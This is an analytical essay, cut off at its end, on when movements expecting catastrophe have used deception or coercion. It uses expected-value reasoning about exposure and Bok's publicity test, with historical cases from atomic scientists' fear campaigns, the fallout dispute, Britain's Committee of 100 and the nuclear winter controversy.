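# Deception and coercion in movements that expect catastrophe: nuclear, animal rights, anti-GMO, climate and AI risk campaigns

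## Why expecting a catastrophe seems to justify deception, and why it may not

Since 1945 several social movements have organised around the belief that a catastrophe is coming or has already begun. Scientists and peace campaigners warned of nuclear war. Later campaigns opposed nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and the burning of fossil fuels, while animal rights groups have fought what they see as a catastrophe already under way on farms and in laboratories. The most recent are the AI risk communities, which include researchers, policy groups, forums and protest groups whose members think advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

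Some people in these movements have lied, sabotaged equipment or threatened their opponents. Most have done none of these things, which is puzzling given that they expect a catastrophe. Brian Martin (2003) observes in *Telling lies for a better world?*, an essay for anarchist activists, that most people would say it is right to lie to Nazis who come to the door asking for hidden Jews. If it is right to lie to save one family, a campaigner who expects millions of deaths seems to have a much stronger reason to inflate a number or invent a document, and perhaps to block a road or break a machine.

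Political leaders have reasoned this way. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt hid the truth from Congress and the public about a clash between the destroyer Greer and a German submarine. According to the public television station WPBS, he told a friend that he was "perfectly willing to mislead and tell untruths if it will help win the war". A campaign group lacks a president's authority and control over official records, so it has more to lose when a lie is exposed.

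### Kinds of deception and coercion

A deceptive tactic is an act meant to make an audience or an opponent believe something that the campaigner thinks is false or misleading. Lying is the clearest example. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when she tells someone something she believes is false, intending them to believe it. A politician who says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, has therefore not lied, even if the weapons do not exist.

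Fabrication adds false evidence, such as a forged memo or a staged photograph, to a false statement. Selective omission can deceive without a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that the former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she met him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering. A campaign does much the same when it quotes the worst of five projections, hoping readers will take it as typical. Disguise can deceive without words, as when someone puts on a police uniform.

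Exaggeration is harder to classify. It means making a claim stronger than the evidence supports, which is deceptive if the speaker is insincere but only a mistake if the speaker believes it. Some people fall in between. The encyclopedia describes a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades someone else that it is. If the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her on one modern definition, even though he never believed it was unsafe. Campaigners who pass on a frightening figure without caring whether it is right are in the same position. Telling them apart from honest believers requires evidence of what they knew at the time, which outsiders seldom have.

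Who is deceived also matters. An undercover investigator who gives a slaughterhouse a false work history deceives the employer to show the public something true. Unlike that lie, staged footage deceives the public and gives it a reason to doubt the movement's factual claims. The philosopher Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978, reissued 1999) has separate chapters on lies to enemies, lies to liars and lies for the public good, and campaigners' excuses often depend on blurring these categories. An investigator who lied only to an employer can go on to mislead the public too, by editing real footage so that a rare event looks routine.

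A coercive tactic makes the consequences of refusing a demand worse instead of persuading anyone that the demand is right. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* uses the word more narrowly, for force or threats that control a person's actions. The wider sense includes boycotts and land occupations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* treats as coercive because they impose burdens on opponents. More severe tactics include blockades, damage to property, covert sabotage such as driving spikes into trees to stop loggers, harassment, threats, and violence against people.

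The terms "civil disobedience" and "direct action" each cover several kinds of act in that range. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking by people who accept the legal consequences. Direct action means acting on a target oneself, by occupation, blockade or sabotage, instead of asking an authority to act. A sit-in at a power station can be both, while sabotage at night by people who mean to escape arrest is only direct action. The form of an act does not determine how much harm it does. According to the same encyclopedia entry, a lawful strike by ambulance workers may have worse consequences than minor vandalism. Some practitioners of nonviolence also reject a sharp line between coercion and persuasion. After the Montgomery bus boycott, Martin Luther King concluded that appeals to conscience needed some coercive power behind them.

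### How the chance of exposure changes the calculation

The argument from high stakes is an argument about expected consequences, so it can be put in numbers. Suppose that a lie lowers the probability of catastrophe by b percentage points if nobody ever exposes it, and raises that probability by c points if somebody does, because officials then stop listening to the people who gave the warning. Let q be the probability of exposure. The lie reduces the danger only if

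(1 − q)b > qc, which is the same as q < b/(b + c).

Suppose a deception lowers the risk by 2 points if it stays hidden (b = 2) and raises it by 6 points if it is exposed (c = 6). The break-even probability of exposure is then 2/8, or 25%. A campaigner who puts the chance of exposure at 10% expects to lower the risk by 1.2 points (0.9 × 2 minus 0.1 × 6). At 40%, she expects to raise it by the same amount.

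The number of lives at stake does not appear in the condition because it multiplies both sides and cancels. If a million people would die in the catastrophe, the lie with a 10% chance of exposure saves 12,000 of them on average, and the lie with a 40% chance loses 12,000. If a billion would die, the figures become 12 million saved and 12 million lost. High stakes can therefore outweigh the moral wrong of lying, which is fixed and looks small beside 12 million lives, but not the practical harm of being caught, which grows at the same rate as the benefit. Someone who argues "so many lives depend on this that we must lie" has counted the benefit but not that harm.

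The answer changes if the truth comes out only after the government has made its decision. Exposure can still make the next warning less credible, or lead to a repeal, but much of the harm comes too late to matter. If c falls from 6 to 1, the break-even probability rises to 2/3, about 67%. If the decision is irreversible and nobody will need the campaigners' word again, c may be zero, and then the lie reduces the danger unless exposure is certain. Short deadlines matter more here than high stakes. President John F. Kennedy's settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, which opens Berreby's *Why Leaders Lie*, is an example of late exposure. Kennedy secured the withdrawal of Soviet missiles from Cuba partly by agreeing to remove American ones from Turkey, and his administration concealed that half of the bargain. The public learned of it years later, long after both sets of missiles were gone.

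Most campaigns last longer than thirteen days, and a false story usually needs more than one lie to support it. If a story depends on three lies, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 27%, which is above the break-even point in the first example.

The benefit b is also uncertain. In *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements* (2014), the economists Hong and Zhao modelled countries deciding whether to join a climate treaty. They found that exaggerating the damage from climate change can increase participation and global welfare after the fact, but that its effect on both is ambiguous when judged in advance. In a reply, *Information manipulation a good idea?*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk asked how anyone could know that an exaggeration would produce the right amount of public response and not draw resources away from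 something more useful. He also asked what would happen to the next campaign once people found out. That second question is about c, but the first is about b and applies even if nobody detects the lie.

An audience may also discount a warning before any lie has been exposed. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) studies an expert who knows how bad a shared harm will be and addresses many people, or countries, who each contribute to it. Each contributor considers only the damage it will suffer itself, while the expert cares about the total. If 100 identical countries each lose one unit from an extra tonne of emissions, each country counts a loss of one and the expert counts 100. The expert therefore wants every country to cut emissions by more than it would choose to even with full information, and has an incentive to overstate the damage. Because the countries can work this out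 and cannot check the message, they ignore it.

In this model, communication tends to fail when many parties contribute to the damage, each suffers little from its own contribution, and uncertainty about the damage is limited. Colo and Pommey believe that real climate experts tell the truth, but that the strategic setting leads audiences to ignore them. Their result depends on listeners who reason carefully about motives and cannot verify the claims, so it fits a debate over long-range forecasts better than one over a leaked document. Where the result applies, exaggerating gains almost nothing because the audience already allows for it, and the audience discounts honest warnings in the same way.

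Withholding information differs from inventing it. In *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, Vosooghi and Caparrós model a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science panel, that controls the release of verifiable information about the cost of emissions. In equilibrium, the body reveals everything once that cost passes a threshold, so even a well-intentioned adviser may have reason to withhold some information when the cost is lower.

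The same inequality applies to coercion if q is the chance of backlash, meaning that a movement's conduct provokes a loss of support, a new restriction or a counter-campaign. An open blockade has no secret to expose, and its value depends on whether the people it inconveniences blame the blockaders or their target.

### When an emergency might excuse a lie

Bok starts from a strong presumption against lying. In *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* (2007), Robert Fullinwider reconstructs this presumption in two steps. First, everyone benefits from living among people who mostly tell the truth, since otherwise nobody could learn anything without checking it in person. Second, a liar depends on that practice without supporting it, so she claims an exemption that she would refuse to others.

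Bok's publicity test is meant to show when the presumption against lying can be overridden. Someone tempted to lie should first look for truthful alternatives, then weigh the arguments, including the effect on the general practice of truth-telling. Then she should ask whether reasonable people would accept her justification if they knew of it, and where possible consult some, including people who do not share her commitments. The lie to the Nazis passes easily. Undercover filming may too, because a public that sees the footage can also judge how the investigator got it. A forged study of a real danger is much less likely to pass, because it is meant to fool the same reasonable public whose agreement it needs.

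Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the test. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. On this view, if a hidden lie would prevent a disaster, people's potential objections count against it only to the extent that they are likely to find out. Critics have long found this elitist; Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. But Brad Hooker, replying in *Publicity in morality* (2010), notes that De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong reasons for transparency in most circumstances.

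So the two sides agree about lies that will probably come out. They disagree about lies that are almost certain to stay hidden, where the answer depends on whether the would-be liar can recognise such a lie. Bok thought that liars judge this poorly, and that they easily find good reasons for lying while the people they deceive hardly ever see any. Moral conviction, the feeling that a position is a matter of basic right and wrong rather than preference, may widen this gap, and psychologists have tested that possibility in experiments. A campaigner who puts the chance of exposure at 10% when it is really 30% expects the lie to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.2 points, but it raises the risk by 0.4 points.

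Her errors are also unlikely to be random. Lusk cites work by Jo Swinnen and colleagues on how competition for donors can bias what policy organisations tell the public, so a claim that seems necessary for the cause may also help the organisation raise money. Martin warns that activist groups can form around deceptions their members keep up among themselves, for example that the group is working well or that the world is ripe for revolution. This suspicion of one's own motives has particularly influenced people worried about AI, partly through Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

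A consequentialist can answer that people should correct their biased estimates, and that a rule against lying will sometimes forbid a lie that would have saved people. That is true, and it is why few writers defend an absolute ban on lying. But people cannot easily correct for a bias they do not notice, and those surest that the emergency is real are the least likely to look for one. Martin allows lies that resist domination but still advises activists to err on the side of truth. That seems the better policy for a campaign that addresses the public over many years. The case for it is weakest when the lie would be a single, urgent one told to a dangerous opponent.

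### Why some movements might show more restraint

Philosophical argument probably explains only part of how campaigners behave. Their circumstances also differ in ways that change how much a lie or a threat would harm them, and five of these differences are worth testing against the historical record.

The most obvious explanation is that some movements depend more than others on trust in experts. A movement that relies mainly on scientists' word loses a great deal when one of them lies, so its c is large. A movement that relies on film, or on consumers' unease about a product, can survive when an expert loses their reputation. If this explanation is right, scientists' groups should correct their own members' errors even when the errors help the cause.

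Time horizons should affect how willing people are to deceive, because those who expect the decisive vote next month have less to fear from exposure next year. They act on the deadline they believe in, which may be wrong. A movement that keeps announcing final deadlines will have to live with the consequences of what it did under the earlier ones.

A movement's central body can enforce an honesty norm, a rule about truthfulness that members expect each other to follow and uphold by criticism, correction or exclusion. In a loose network, anyone can act in the movement's name, and everyone shares the damage. If each of 100 independent activists has only a 2% chance of deciding that a fabrication is justified, the chance that at least one will do so is 87%. The same applies to force. Movements often have a radical flank, whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of the main organisations,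 and a moderate faction of organisations that use conventional, lawful means. Researchers have used experiments to measure the radical flank effect, which is the change, for better or worse, that the radicals cause in support for the moderates or their aims. However, a disciplined organisation can also keep secrets better, so central control may reduce the number of lies but make them harder to detect.

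Campaigners who catch a company or a ministry lying may treat this as an excuse to lie themselves, or may conclude that their own reliability is their one advantage over a richer opponent. The excuse is weak when they lie to the public, because the public did not lie to them.

Legal liability is the last of the five. In comparing morality and law, Alexander and Sherwin (2003) survey various legal rules that regulate deception. Campaigners who trespass, defame a company or destroy property face further penalties. Fear of lawsuits might restrain established groups, which have offices and money a court could take, while pushing risky acts towards anonymous cells that have no such assets. It should also discourage specific accusations more than vague predictions of doom, which give nobody in particular grounds to sue.

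### The difficulty of attributing outcomes

Successful deception tends to stay hidden, which distorts any history of it. Suppose campaigners told 100 lies and outsiders discovered 20. A historian who knew only about those 20 would see an exposure rate of 100%, when the real rate was 20%, below the 25% break-even point in the first example. For the same reason, a movement with no known lies may have been honest or may have hidden its lies well. Historians can partly correct for this with memoirs, opened archives and court files, but these sources over-represent organisations that kept records.

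Policies also have many causes. A government that cancels a project after a misleading campaign may have been responding to rising costs, an accident or a coming election, so the timing alone does not show that the campaign caused the decision. Stronger evidence would show that the officials responsible believed the false claim or feared the disruption, and ideally that a comparable place without the campaign decided the other way. Even then, activists may have turned to sabotage because their movement was already losing.

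Findings about one tactic also do not apply automatically to similar ones. HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021) criticises theorists who apply evidence that violence alienates the public to all "uncivil" disobedience, including covert or evasive acts that hurt nobody. The five explanations are similarly hard to separate because they overlap. For example, a scientific society depends on trust, has a central office and is easy to sue, so its restraint fits three of them equally well.

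If a predicted catastrophe never happens, the danger may have been imaginary, or the warning may have led people to prevent it. The absence of a disaster therefore cannot show that the people who predicted it were wrong, let alone that they were lying. Showing that they lied requires evidence of what they believed when they gave the warning.

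## Scientists and campaigners warn of nuclear war, 1945 to 1991

Some of the earliest campaigners against nuclear weapons had helped build the bomb in the wartime Manhattan Project. Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, they formed local associations and joined them into the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They had little money and no mass membership, but the public trusted their expertise. Over the next 45 years, scientists drew on that trust in three large campaigns. They called for international control of the bomb, opposed testing it in the open air, and warned that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the whole planet.

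### Fear as a case for international control, 1945 to 1947

The atomic scientists believed that there was no defence against the bomb, that other countries would soon learn to make it, and that only an international authority could prevent an arms race. But President Harry Truman told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in October 1945 that he thought the Soviets would never develop a bomb, according to Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*. The Soviets tested one less than four years later.

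The public was not persuaded either. In a poll that month, only 17% of Americans wanted the new United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, while 85% approved of Truman's use of them. On 14 February 1946 William Higinbotham, chairman of the FAS, wrote to the War Advertising Council, the advertising industry's public service body, asking it to run a campaign for world control of atomic energy. From late summer, announcers read the Council's messages on popular radio programmes such as Bob Hope's. In one message, they told listeners that ignorance about the atom was a keg of dynamite they were sitting on.

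The FAS had also put together *One World or None* (1946), a book of essays by Albert Einstein, Oppenheimer and others. In one essay, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima, described what the same destruction would look like in Manhattan. Magazines were more lurid. A 1947 *Reader's Digest* article imagined an attack that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing, including people crushed as they fled.

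The scientists frightened people on purpose and often admitted it. The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946 with the words "I write this to frighten you." In *Fallout*, a collection of essays on America and the bomb, the historian Boyer (1998) also quotes their private letters. The office manager of the Chicago group advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and add some scientific background. An editor at *Reader's Digest* asked Oppenheimer to help with an article that would be as sensational as the facts allowed, counting as facts those "which are true or which could be true".

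That last phrase comes close to permitting exaggeration, and the exact death toll made an invented number look like a statistic. But readers could see that the attack was imaginary, and the scientists' main claims about the bomb were accurate. The government's claims were less accurate. In September 1945 the journalist Wilfred Burchett reported from Hiroshima that people uninjured by the blast were dying of an "atomic plague". They had radiation sickness, but American officials told him he had fallen for Japanese propaganda and revoked his press credentials.

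Several sympathisers objected to the use of fear at the time. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what cooperation could achieve, and the critic Lewis Mumford thought people would stop listening. David Lilienthal chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the American nuclear programme. In 1947 he complained that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years. He had his own reasons to prefer a cheerful view of the atom, but he had also helped write the plan that the scientists supported.

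That plan would have placed dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international agency. Under the version presented to the United Nations in June 1946, the United States would keep its bombs until controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the talks soon deadlocked. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him.

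Boyer thinks the fear campaign helped produce this result. In his view, its main effect was "probably" to build support for stockpiling, because people who had learned how terrible the bomb was concluded that they would be safest with more bombs than anyone else. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the campaign's leaders, came to the same view in January 1951. He wrote that the scientists had left Americans "half-educated", convinced of the bomb's power but not of the need to negotiate.

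Melillo blames the way the scientists ran the campaign. They disagreed about whether to seek a stronger United Nations or a world government, and they could not raise the money for a pamphlet to accompany the radio messages. The messages told listeners to inform themselves and form discussion groups, but did not tell them what to demand.

The conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union seems a better explanation than either. Even a perfect campaign could at most have changed Truman's position, and a treaty also needed the consent of Joseph Stalin, who was already building his own bomb. Boyer himself lists Soviet policy and anti-communism among the causes of the movement's decline. The Soviet test and the Korean War would have frightened Americans whatever the scientists had said, so nobody can tell how much of the demand for more weapons came from the campaign. Rabinowitch's criticism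 still has merit, because describing a burning city persuades people to support disarmament only if they already believe disarmament would work.

### The fallout dispute, 1954 to 1963

The second campaign concerned harm that was already happening. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb equal to 15 million tons of TNT in the Marshall Islands. *Better Dead than Red, or Not?* (Fazzi, 2024) describes how the fallout forced 236 islanders to leave their homes and reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, with 23 men aboard. The boat's radioman died a few months later from complications of radiation sickness.

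Smaller amounts of fallout travelled around the world. It contained strontium-90, which behaves like calcium in the body, so it passes from grass to cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) mentions radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. He writes that by then there was a "full-blown fallout scare".

The US Atomic Energy Commission carried out the nuclear tests and was the main official source of information about their dangers. In February 1955 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that the average American had received about as much radiation from all the tests so far as from one chest X-ray. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said in 1957 that about 10,000 people had died or were dying of leukaemia because of the tests. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against testing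 signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

Both claims could have been true. The world had about 2.9 billion people, so 10,000 deaths meant a risk of roughly 1 in 290,000 per person. Few people would worry about a personal risk that small, though most would be appalled by 10,000 deaths. Strauss chose to present the dose to one person and Pauling the total, and each choice suited the policy he supported.

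Each also left out something important. An average dose hid the much higher doses that some people received, such as children who drank milk from contaminated pastures and families downwind of the Nevada test site. Pauling's totals depended on the assumption, which nobody could then verify, that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. If radiation did no harm below some threshold, most of the victims he counted would not have been harmed.

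Pauling's largest numbers covered a very long period. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture in December 1963, he estimated that radioactive carbon-14 from nuclear tests would cause 1.5 million children to be born with gross defects and about 15 million deaths before birth or in childhood. Carbon-14 takes more than 5,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so most of these cases lay in the distant future. Pauling said they would occur only if humanity survived, but a reader who saw only the totals could easily have taken them for a forecast about living people's children.

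Later research supports Pauling more on cancer than on inherited defects. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 thyroid cancers among Americans. Most thyroid cancers are treatable, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with official reassurance. Long studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have not detected an increase in inherited defects, so Pauling's genetic estimates look much too high, although nothing suggests that he disbelieved them.

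There is more evidence of bad faith on the government's side. Boyer describes the federal response to the fallout scare as a disinformation campaign, and Fazzi traces the habit of playing down radiation to the 1940s. In 1946 Shields Warren, who later ran the AEC's medical division, said that the bombs dropped on Japan had "no residual effect of any significance" on the survivors. Some scientists responded by trying to be more careful than the government. In St Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, which the biologist Barry Commoner helped to found, set out to give people facts and let them decide about testing for themselves. It collected tens of thousands of children's milk teeth. Its first results, published in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born during the 1950s, which was much harder to dismiss than an estimate about future generations.

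Pauling's opponents attacked his loyalty as well as his calculations. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him gather signatures, and he refused to give them.

The campaign affected policy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles acknowledged that the tests were damaging public opinion, and President Dwight Eisenhower announced a moratorium that began in 1958. The Soviet Union ended the pause in 1961 with a large series of explosions. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave the American and Soviet governments a new reason to reach an agreement, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Boyer writes that public fear played a "crucial role" in creating the pressure for the treaty.

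The terms of the treaty are consistent with that judgement. They banned the tests that caused the fallout the public feared, but allowed underground tests, which governments wanted to continue and which were hard to detect from abroad. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Fear of contaminated milk had therefore done a great deal to reduce contamination but very little to slow the arms race, and much of the public lost interest once the fallout stopped.

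### The Committee of 100

In Britain, campaigners disagreed about whether to break the law. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in 1958 with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as president and Canon John Collins as chairman. It wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons and relied on marches, meetings and pressure on the Labour Party. That strategy seemed to be working in October 1960, when Labour's annual conference voted for unilateral disarmament.

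Russell nevertheless resigned that month to lead the Committee of 100, which planned mass civil disobedience. He thought that nuclear war was likely if policy did not change soon, and that orderly marches no longer attracted enough attention. The committee's founding leaflet was titled *Act or Perish*. Collins and most of CND's leaders feared that lawbreaking would drive away the respectable supporters they needed, particularly in the Labour Party.

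The committee's sit-downs were open and nonviolent. Police arrested more than 1,300 people in and around Trafalgar Square on 17 September 1961, a few days after a court sent Russell, then 89, to prison for a week. The authorities became harsher when the committee began targeting military bases. After it tried to occupy the Wethersfield airfield that December, a court convicted six organisers under the Official Secrets Act and sentenced five of them to 18 months in prison.

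Russell's language also grew more extreme. In a 1961 speech he said that Harold Macmillan and John F. Kennedy, the British and American leaders, were much more wicked than Hitler. That was a moral judgement and presumably sincere, but the remark made it easy for newspapers to portray him as a crank.

It is hard to say whether this radical flank helped or harmed CND. Labour reversed its vote in October 1961, less than three weeks after the Trafalgar Square arrests, but the arrests may not have been the cause. The party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had spent the year organising against the earlier vote, and several trade unions had already changed sides. CND's Easter marches remained very large in 1962. Both organisations shrank after the test ban, CND despite its moderates' caution. The committee's lawbreaking had brought it prison sentences and publicity but had not changed British nuclear policy.

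### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, when arms talks had stalled and American officials were again telling citizens how to prepare for an attack. A grassroots "freeze" campaign called for a halt to testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Boyer took part, but he was uneasy when the paediatrician Helen Caldicott mourned, in front of a large audience, the children who would die in a future war. He thought terror could backfire, as it had in the 1940s. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan offered the same worried public a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which by Boyer's account undercut the freeze campaign.

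In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could block much of the sun's light. Five American scientists then worked out how this would affect temperatures. They became known as TTAPS, from the first letters of the surnames of Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan.

Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and burning buildings, plastics and fuel give off black soot. The heat of the fires carries the soot upwards, and it can keep rising after it leaves the fire because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay there for years while winds spread it around the globe. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, but heat from the ground still escapes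 into space, so the surface cools.

In the TTAPS group's main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures on land fell to about −20°C after a month, which was more than 20°C below normal. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports a drop of 15 to 25°C in the global average, which understates the group's prediction for land.

Sagan was the best-known scientist in America, thanks to his television series *Cosmos*. On 30 October 1983 he described the group's findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than 10 million households. A scientific conference in Washington, with a television link to Moscow, began the next day. The group's paper did not appear in the journal *Science* until 23 December. Sagan thought nuclear war was the greatest danger facing humanity, and he believed a journal article alone would not change the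 minds of those in the Reagan administration who thought such a war could be won.

*Parade*'s readers learned that the land would cool to −25°C, except along narrow strips of coast, and that a war of only 100 megatons could have almost the same effect. Sagan told them that more than 100 scientists had examined the work and that the remaining arguments were about details. Some of those details were large:

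- The model had one dimension. It calculated conditions at different heights but could not represent winds, seasons or the flow of warm air from the oceans to the land.
- It dealt crudely with rain, which might remove much of the smoke before it spread.
- The 100-megaton war was a special case. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, a study of the politics behind the research, points out that it divided the explosive power among 1,000 bombs and assumed that they would set fire to a great many cities, all of a convenient size. A more realistic attack of the same total power might have caused little cooling.

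The *Science* paper discussed the moderating effect of the oceans in its text, but Martin found that most readers noticed only the extreme results in its summary and tables. A companion paper on the biological effects, led by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, assumed a 10,000-megaton war and raised the possibility of human extinction without explaining how everyone would die. Martin offers Tasmania as a counterexample because it is an island in the southern hemisphere with hydroelectric power, a small population and many sheep.

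Ehrlich's group concentrated on the worst cases because, they argued, political leaders should know what the most dangerous wars might do. That is sensible for a danger on this scale, since a 10% chance of global famine matters even if it is not the likeliest outcome. But it requires the writer to label the worst case as the worst case. *Parade*'s readers could not tell whether the deep freeze was a central forecast or a severe possibility. Sagan therefore exaggerated, but he did not lie, since he seems to have believed every word.

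### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwait oil fires

More detailed models produced less cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, the latter also known for his later remarks on honesty in climate science, published results in *Foreign Affairs* from a three-dimensional model that included warmth from the oceans. In the model, a summer war cooled northern land by roughly 10°C, for weeks rather than months. They judged the original predictions of global apocalypse very unlikely. Others called this milder outcome a "nuclear autumn". Martin notes that the two scientists refused to treat it as a rejection of the basic idea. A sharp chill in July could still destroy harvests and cause mass starvation.

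Sagan made the same mistake again before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was threatening to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and he and Turco warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of Asia. Sagan debated the physicist S. Fred Singer on television that January. Singer expected the smoke to stay low and wash out within days. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over parts of the Gulf went black at midday and temperatures there fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and it did not disrupt Asia's harvests.

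Singer had been much closer to the truth. Sagan admitted the error in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995) and wrote that he had not sufficiently stressed how uncertain the calculations were. The oil fires did not disprove nuclear winter, because burning wells differ from burning cities, and smoke from some very large forest fires has since reached the stratosphere. But the oil fires did show how much the theory depends on the height that smoke reaches, which is still the main point in dispute.

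Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, reviewed the research for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military. The main temperature estimates in their review are these:

| Period of study | War assumed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 (TTAPS) | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | Land at about −20°C after a month |
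| Early 1990s | US–Soviet | Land 10 to 20°C colder |
| Late 2000s | US–Russian | World 7 to 8°C colder for years, still 4°C colder after a decade |
| 2007 | India–Pakistan | World 1.25°C colder for years |
| 2014 | India–Pakistan | World 1.1°C colder in the first year, 1.6°C at the worst |
| 2018 (Los Alamos) | India–Pakistan | Small, brief changes and no nuclear winter |
| 2020 (Livermore) | India–Pakistan | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter than in the 2014 study |

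The global averages include the oceans, which cool slowly, so a global fall of 7 or 8°C means a considerably larger fall in the middle of a continent. The Los Alamos team simulated the same war with the same climate model as the 2014 study, but the two groups disagreed about how much material would burn, whether the fires would merge into a firestorm, and therefore how high the soot would rise.

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) thinks institutional interests explain much of the disagreement. University scientists tend to find severe effects, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt them. The pattern is real, but the team at Livermore, which is also a weapons laboratory, found more cooling than Los Alamos had.

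The most recent official assessment is the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested. Its committee ran no models of its own and did not endorse any temperature figure. It found large uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the failure of crops, particularly in how cities burn. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today. It proposed a war with 2,000 warheads as the largest case for future studies. As Ross reads the report, scientists largely agree that large amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world, but disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there.

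The committee asked federal agencies to compare their models systematically. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a lecture by TTAPS author Toon, states that no agency had yet started a research programme. A United Nations panel's own assessment was still under way in November, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), and Ross expects it in 2027.

### What Sagan's presentation cost

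The publicity probably helped research at first. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies by more than 25 researchers in the eight years after the TTAPS paper. The US government paid for many of these studies, and Congress held hearings and ordered the Department of Defense to review the findings. Research nearly stopped between 1994 and 2006. Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but they think the mixture of science and politics contributed. Sagan's known opposition to nuclear weapons gave officials an excuse to ignore results they disliked, and his overstatement made that excuse more plausible.

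There is little evidence that nuclear winter changed policy in either direction. Sagan wanted arsenals cut to between 500 and 2,000 warheads, a level he thought too low to cause a climatic disaster. The Department of Defense concluded in 1985 that the findings only strengthened the case for deterrence, and Reagan cited them in support of his missile shield. The Soviet government used them to argue for its arms control proposals. According to Smithsonian magazine, Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. His remark is some evidence of influence, but he had many other reasons to want fewer weapons, and Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected the arms reductions of the late 1980s. Those reductions also went ahead after the 1986 revision, so the exaggeration did not visibly obstruct them.

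The damage to Sagan's reputation is easier to see. The physicist Edward Teller, who favoured a larger arsenal, called him a "propagandizer", though according to Smithsonian magazine, Teller himself selected data to exaggerate the Soviet threat. In 1986 the *Wall Street Journal* published an attack by Russell Seitz, a Harvard associate, who said the TTAPS group had passed off conjecture as fact. The group defended its work and its peer review, but it also disparaged Seitz's credentials, and Martin found parts of Turco's description of him inaccurate. In 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting Sagan. Many of them disliked his fame, so nuclear winter was at most part of the reason.

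Some of his opponents would have attacked any version of the hypothesis, because it threatened the missile shield and the idea of a winnable war. But a more careful *Parade* article would have given the many scientists with no stake in the shield less to object to, and it could still have warned the public that a nuclear war might starve countries that took no part in it.

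## Opposition to nuclear power, 1970s to 2026

After the oil price rise of 1973, Western governments planned many nuclear power stations. Campaigners found that they could reach the building sites, unlike missile silos. The stations also had owners with debts and neighbours who could object to them.

### The Clamshell Alliance at Seabrook

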